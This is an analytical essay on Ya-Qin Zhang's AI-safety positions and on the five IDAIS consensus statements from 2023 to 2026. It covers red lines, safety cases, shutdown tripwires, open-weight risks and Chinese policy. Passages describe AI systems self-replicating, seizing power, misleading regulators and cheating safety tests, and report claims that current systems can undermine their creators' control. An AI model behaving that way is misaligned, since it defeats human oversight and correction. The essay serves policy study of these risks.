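Zhang favours open models. In the Global Times interview he credited DeepSeek and others with making AI available to poorer countries, and in the late 2025 editorial he predicted an industry about 80 percent open and 20 percent closed. He wrote that open models spread knowledge and lower the barriers to innovation. Chinese developers add that security teams can inspect and modify these models for defence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

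This is the weakest part of his position. The editorial describes the rising danger of biological and chemical misuse on the same page as the 80 percent forecast, but doesn't connect them. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, nobody can withdraw it, and users can remove its safeguards. His 2024 demand for registration covered open copies, so he had seen the problem. The IDAIS statement from London in April 2026, published by Tsinghua AIR (2026), supports testing before release and delay where needed, because open-weight releases are irreversible.

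Zhang wants the United States and China to cooperate, and he also expects China to do well. He proposes joint laboratories, shared technical standards and a standing mechanism for coordination. In 2025 he told the Global Times that China had been a follower or a bystander in three industrial revolutions and could lead the fourth, and that it had always been open to cooperation. In the editorial he predicted that eight to ten companies would dominate frontier models worldwide by 2026, with three or four of them Chinese. He does not discuss how competition between those companies might lead them to skip safety work, a large omission for someone who calls geopolitical division the biggest risk.

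Zhang does not call for a pause in AI development in any of these essays and interviews. In March 2024 he urged scientists and entrepreneurs to develop and govern AI at the same time. In June 2026 he was talking about investors and robot start-ups when he told 海若镜 and 巴芮 that people should cool down and not be impatient. His red line on self-improvement would restrain one important kind of progress, but only where humans had not approved it.

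### Texts signed outside IDAIS

Zhang co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), published in Science on 20 May 2024. The paper lists large-scale social harm, malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control as possible results of autonomous AI. As a co-author, Zhang answers for the argument in more detail than he would by signing a letter. He and his co-authors ask large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A developer with a research budget of $3 billion would spend at least $1 billion, compared with $300 million under the 10 percent that Zhang had proposed in Beijing two months earlier.

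He also signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the United Nations General Assembly session that opened in September 2025. The call's website lists him among more than 300 prominent supporters. They urge governments to reach a political agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement. The organisers give examples, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, but the campaign endorses no particular line, and signatories take on no duties themselves.

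Supporters of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 hold that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zhang made the same comparison in 2024. Supporters of the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, want its development prohibited until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. That demand goes well beyond anything in Zhang's own proposals. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences discussed it with a People's Daily commentator in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). Only the published lists of names can settle whether Zhang signed either statement.

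### Optimism and warning together

The joint texts Zhang signs differ from what he says alone mainly in emphasis and in cost to developers. The joint texts focus on catastrophe, and their proposals would be more expensive for developers. In interviews, he treats catastrophe as one topic among many and the technical problems as solvable. The difference does not seem to depend on whether his audience is foreign or Chinese, since he wrote about existential risk, compulsory registration and shutdown in Chinese on his own institute's website.

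In his favour, a person can consistently believe that a technology will probably turn out well and that a small chance of disaster justifies large precautions, as people do when they fly and support strict aviation rules. Zhang's optimism probably also helps him with executives and officials who would stop listening to someone who wanted their projects closed. His warnings are harder to dismiss as an outsider's fears because he built products at Microsoft and Baidu.

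One objection to Zhang's optimism is that it suits his position. He sits on the boards of four public companies, according to Tsinghua AIR, and ten companies that came out of the institute have raised about 15 billion yuan at a combined valuation of 150 billion yuan, roughly $20 billion. Zhang told 海若镜 and 巴芮 that this valuation meant little, and it does not show what he personally stands to gain. The more serious objection is that someone who compares AI to nuclear weapons should be able to say why the technical risks can be overcome and what evidence would persuade him that they cannot. Zhang has said when to switch off a dangerous system, but not when developers should stop building more powerful ones.

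## The joint statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety

Under the IDAIS statements, a developer who cannot show that a system is safe may not release it. Zhang's own essays do not include this limit. Scientists wrote five statements between October 2023 and April 2026, and the limit changed considerably over that period.

### How the meetings work

Zhang convened the first meeting with two Turing Award winners, Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, and with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. FAR.AI, an American non-profit research group, organised it with Russell's research centre and the Ditchley Foundation. FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) gives the meeting's purpose as building a shared understanding of the risks, informing talks between governments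 and preparing further cooperation. The Safe AI Forum, which Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded as a project of FAR.AI, has hosted or co-hosted the meetings since. The forum takes no money from corporate AI labs.

Each meeting lasts two to four days. Scientists and governance experts discuss research and possible rules, then draft and sign a statement. At three of the meetings they also presented it to influential people. The audience in Beijing was made up of senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, who had founded Microsoft's Beijing lab and now had his own AI company. The audience in Venice included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and the one in Shanghai again included senior officials and technology executives.

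### Oxford, October 2023

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, and 19 people signed the statement. The Center for Human-Compatible AI published it in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) on 31 October, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The signatories warned that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction and that future systems might escape human control. They thought that even systems that do what their designers want could weaken existing institutions. They wrote that these dangers together might amount to an existential risk in the coming decades.

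The signatories wanted governments to register every model above a capability threshold, including open-source copies. Zhang repeated this demand almost word for word in 2024. Governments would also monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and require outside audits. Developers would have to tell the authorities in advance how they expected their systems to behave in tests and after release. This is a useful check because a wrong prediction shows that a developer does not understand its own system.

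The signatories asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and governments to fund independent research in at least the same proportion. They also called for red lines and the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, but did not say what the lines were.

### Beijing, March 2024

Five months later, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the participants named five things that no AI system should do:

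- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other lines.

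The other four rules depend on the rule against deception, because regulators would enforce them mostly through tests, which a deceptive system could cheat. Inspectors would need numerical thresholds to apply the words "unduly", "substantially" and "serious". A company might also argue that one signature on an automated research programme is explicit human approval for every later improvement.

For enforcement, the signatories proposed that countries adopt matching rules and undergo an international audit of their compliance. A country that failed the audit would lose access to global markets. The penalty is severe, but the United States and China, which have the largest AI industries, would have to agree to impose it on each other.

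The statement repeated the demand for a third of research budgets. Zhang's own proposal, later that month, was 10 percent.

### Venice, September 2024

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, took part in the Venice meeting. She told The New York Times that the world had no plan for a model that began to improve itself. If that happened in six months, she asked, "who are you going to call?" IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed an international body through which national safety authorities would agree on how to register models and report incidents, on tripwires (warning signs that require action) and on contingency plans.

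The participants also proposed a way to keep models from crossing the Beijing red lines. Authorities would set early-warning thresholds, capability levels at which a model comes close to a line. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training or release. Monitoring would continue afterwards, with automatic checks that the assumptions in the safety case still held. For example, if a developer had argued that a model was safe because it had no internet connection, a check that detected a connection would shut the model down.

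The signatories also proposed research on verification, so that a government could confirm a developer's test results, and eventually another country's declarations of large training runs, without learning commercial or military secrets. They suggested outside audits, software that records what a developer has done, and mechanisms built into AI chips.

The participants wanted international funds for this work to grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development. The version that Gardels printed in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* has a target of one third, and describes a safety case more loosely, as showing a low probability of harm. Gardels probably had an earlier draft, in which case the participants made the standard of proof stricter and dropped the one-third target before publication.

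### Shanghai, July 2025

The fourth meeting, in Shanghai, dealt with deception. Earlier signatories had mostly described loss of control as a future danger. The Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They asked for safety assurance from developers, red lines that outsiders can verify, and research into systems that are safe by design rather than through safeguards added later.

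Concordia AI wrote in its *Special Edition* (2025) that much of this echoed the earlier texts, but with greater urgency. Concordia AI is a Chinese AI safety organisation, and its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the statement.

### London, April 2026

The Safe AI Forum and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative organised the fifth meeting, held at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026. The participants shifted their focus from AI systems that disobey people to the misuse of AI. They were most concerned about non-state actors, from terrorist groups to lone individuals, using AI for cyberattacks and later for biological weapons. The statement, which Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) published in Chinese and English, mentions loss of control only as one of the broader risks ahead.

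To counter cyberattacks, they wanted developers to give trusted defenders early access to powerful models to fix weaknesses before a wider release. Users of the most dangerous models would have to prove their identity. Leading AI countries would share signs of misuse, and governments would modernise old systems in critical infrastructure.

On biology, the signatories made screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders an immediate priority. They also wanted developers of open-weight models to remove the most dangerous biological information from the training data. Users who remove a downloaded model's safeguards would find it harder to restore information left out of its training data, though the signatories conceded that filtering would only slow the spread of such knowledge.

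The participants also forecast that, on current trends, non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, by about April 2027. Criminal groups were already using general-purpose AI in attacks before the meeting, according to an international safety report that ASIS International summarised. Infosecurity Magazine's *Window to Tackle Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks Narrowing, Tech Giants Warn* reported that on 27 August 2026 more than 100 technology and security companies warned of a "narrowing window" to prepare. The companies expected AI-enabled attacks to become far more widespread and sophisticated in the coming months.

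These reports fit the forecast but do not confirm it, because many of the companies sell AI or security products and were also describing what they expected to happen. The forecast will be hard to judge because the participants did not specify which capabilities they meant. If a small group without specialists carried out an attack that once needed a government's resources, that would be good evidence that the participants were right.

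### The developer's duty to show safety

Some version of this duty appears in all five statements:

| Meeting | What developers would have to do |
|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | Show regulators, before release and during the training of the most advanced models, that a system will not cross red lines |
| Beijing, 2024 | Show this convincingly, for example through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs |
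| Venice, 2024 | Submit a safety case for any model above an early-warning threshold, subject to independent audit |
| Shanghai, 2025 | Evaluate and attack their own advanced models before release, and monitor them before and after it |
| London, 2026 | Test models that pass an agreed cyber threshold, and delay release where necessary, under a legal compact |

The early versions are very demanding. In Venice the signatories wrote that testing gives only a rough understanding of a model and that the science needed to control advanced AI does not yet exist. A regulator who applied the Oxford rule literally might therefore have to block every frontier model. Russell accepted this and said that developers who could not demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." Zhang signed the same text but has not called for a pause in his own essays and interviews.

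The London rule is easier to meet. Developers could release most models immediately, and the others would face tests and a delay that need not be permanent. The signatories did not say what should happen to a model that is still dangerous when the delay ends. But they wanted the rule to be law, and governments to be able to test models themselves instead of relying on developers. A government could start work on that now, but nobody knows how to write the mathematical proof that the Beijing signatories had in mind.

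### Zhang's part

Zhang was one of four conveners in Oxford and Venice, and he attended both meetings and the one in London. He signed the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements, and Futurism named him among the Venice signatories at the time. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) records that he also signed in London. He probably attended the Beijing meeting, since he works there, but his signature does not prove it, because Geoffrey Hinton signed the Venice statement remotely.

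He also signed the Shanghai statement. A copy of the IDAIS website lists him among the statement's signatories, directly after Hinton, Yao and Bengio. Concordia AI does not mention him, but it names only some of the people who signed.

FAR.AI and the Safe AI Forum organised the dialogues, and the participants do not say who proposed which clause, so nobody can attribute a particular demand to Ya-Qin Zhang. His most useful contribution may have been his contacts in Chinese industry. Hongjiang Zhang, his former colleague at Microsoft, signed the first three statements. Edward Tian, chairman of AsiaInfo, one of AIR's first corporate partners, signed in Beijing. These connections do not show that Ya-Qin Zhang recruited either man. Hongjiang Zhang had been the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which co-hosted the Beijing meeting, so the organisers would have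 wanted him anyway.

At Oxford, Zhang said it was crucial for governments and companies to "invest heavily in frontier AI safety research and engineering". Yao talked about working as a global community, while Bengio and Russell talked about what developers must prove. Of the four, only Zhang, a former executive, talked about investment and engineering.

### Have governments used the statements?

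According to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Zhang said in Venice that many governments, "including China", had used the statements as "a critical and credible source of references" for policies and regulations. He did not name a policy. Only the Oxford and Beijing statements existed by then, and the older one had been public for less than a year.

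The scientists had access to officials. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that the Chinese officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement. That is the organisers' account of their guests' reaction, and officials can express enthusiasm without committing to anything.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is better evidence. It began work in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the government safety institutes in Britain and the United States. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews, credits a group of well-connected experts with building it, especially Yao, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises China's cabinet. All three have signed IDAIS statements,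 and Singer and his co-authors think the group may be influencing China's leaders.

But the same experts had other reasons to found the association. Some Chinese scientists had worried about AI safety since the late 2010s. Chinese experts had also attended the Bletchley summit and signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, then saw Britain and the United States set up their institutes. IDAIS was one of several places where they encountered the same ideas. Singer and colleagues also say the government supported the association mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. In mid-2025 the association was not testing frontier models, and it had not led to binding safety rules for Chinese developers.

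China's government took some of its positions on AI too early for IDAIS to have influenced them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studies catastrophic risk from AI, collected these positions in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In July 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations said that people must be able to press a stop button. In October 2023, the month of the first IDAIS meeting, the foreign ministry issued its Global AI Governance Initiative, which supported an international institution to govern AI. Xi Jinping's call in July 2026 to keep AI under human control is therefore weak evidence of the scientists' influence.

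Later policies resemble the statements more closely. In July 2025 the World AI Conference in Shanghai released an action plan that included shared safety testing, emergency response and exchange of information about threats. Venice participants had asked for similar measures ten months earlier. But Concordia AI points out that the central government did not issue the plan directly and that nobody had clear responsibility for carrying it out. Twenty-two Chinese companies had by then signed voluntary safety commitments, which are much weaker than a duty to convince a regulator.

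In September 2026 China and the United States held their first AI dialogue during a visit by Xi and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called for joint "guardrails and brakes", according to *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). The channel resembles part of the Venice plan, though the two governments may have arrived at it independently, since rival powers have kept hotlines since the Cold War. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries agreed to found in July, is further from what the scientists wanted. The Venice signatories had wanted a body of safety authorities, whereas the organization's core priorities include building countries' AI capacity, according to Yicai's *China's Industrial AI Offers Path to Bridging Global Digital Divide* (2026).

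Beijing has been less receptive to measures that might slow its own developers. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down, and two rival chief executives agreed. Two days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, answered that "fear-mongering" would disrupt global AI governance (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). On the weekend of Amodei's call, China's minister of state security published an essay on six risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime, according to Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026).

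The government evidently takes some dangers seriously, but its security minister is worried about political stability, which is not the IDAIS scientists' concern. It also has strategic reasons to refuse. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, described AI as a "core sovereignty capability" for China in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

Guo was replying to American executives, and no IDAIS statement asks for a general slowdown, but a government that wanted the Oxford rule would have to accept some delay. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" at a Hong Kong forum that Tsinghua co-hosted in December 2026. He wanted regulation to make systems trustworthy without holding back the technology, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal,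 2026).

Zhang's claim may well be true in a weak sense, since Chinese officials heard the proposals directly and some signatories advise those officials, but nobody has shown that any Chinese rule would be different without IDAIS.

### Statements that bind nobody

A critic can object that the scientists have no power to carry out what they sign. An IDAIS statement does not oblige any government to set up a registry or any developer to submit a safety case.

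Gardels, co-founder of the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice meeting, defends IDAIS by comparing it with the Pugwash conferences, which brought scientists from East and West together from 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. Like IDAIS, the conferences bound nobody, but Gardels credits them with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. They won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. He argues that disinterested scientists who know a technology from the inside have a moral weight that companies and governments lack.

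The comparison with Pugwash supports patience, because the first of those treaties came six years after the first conference and IDAIS is only three years old. It fits less well in other respects. Governments owned the nuclear weapons and could give them up by treaty, while private companies build most frontier AI. Some IDAIS signatories also have interests in the industry. The chief executive of the Chinese AI developer Zhipu and ByteDance's head of research both signed in Beijing, and Zhang sits on company boards and runs an institute that works with industry. But unlike the Pugwash scientists, who had no warheads to give up, these signatories can press their own organisations to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety without waiting for a treaty.
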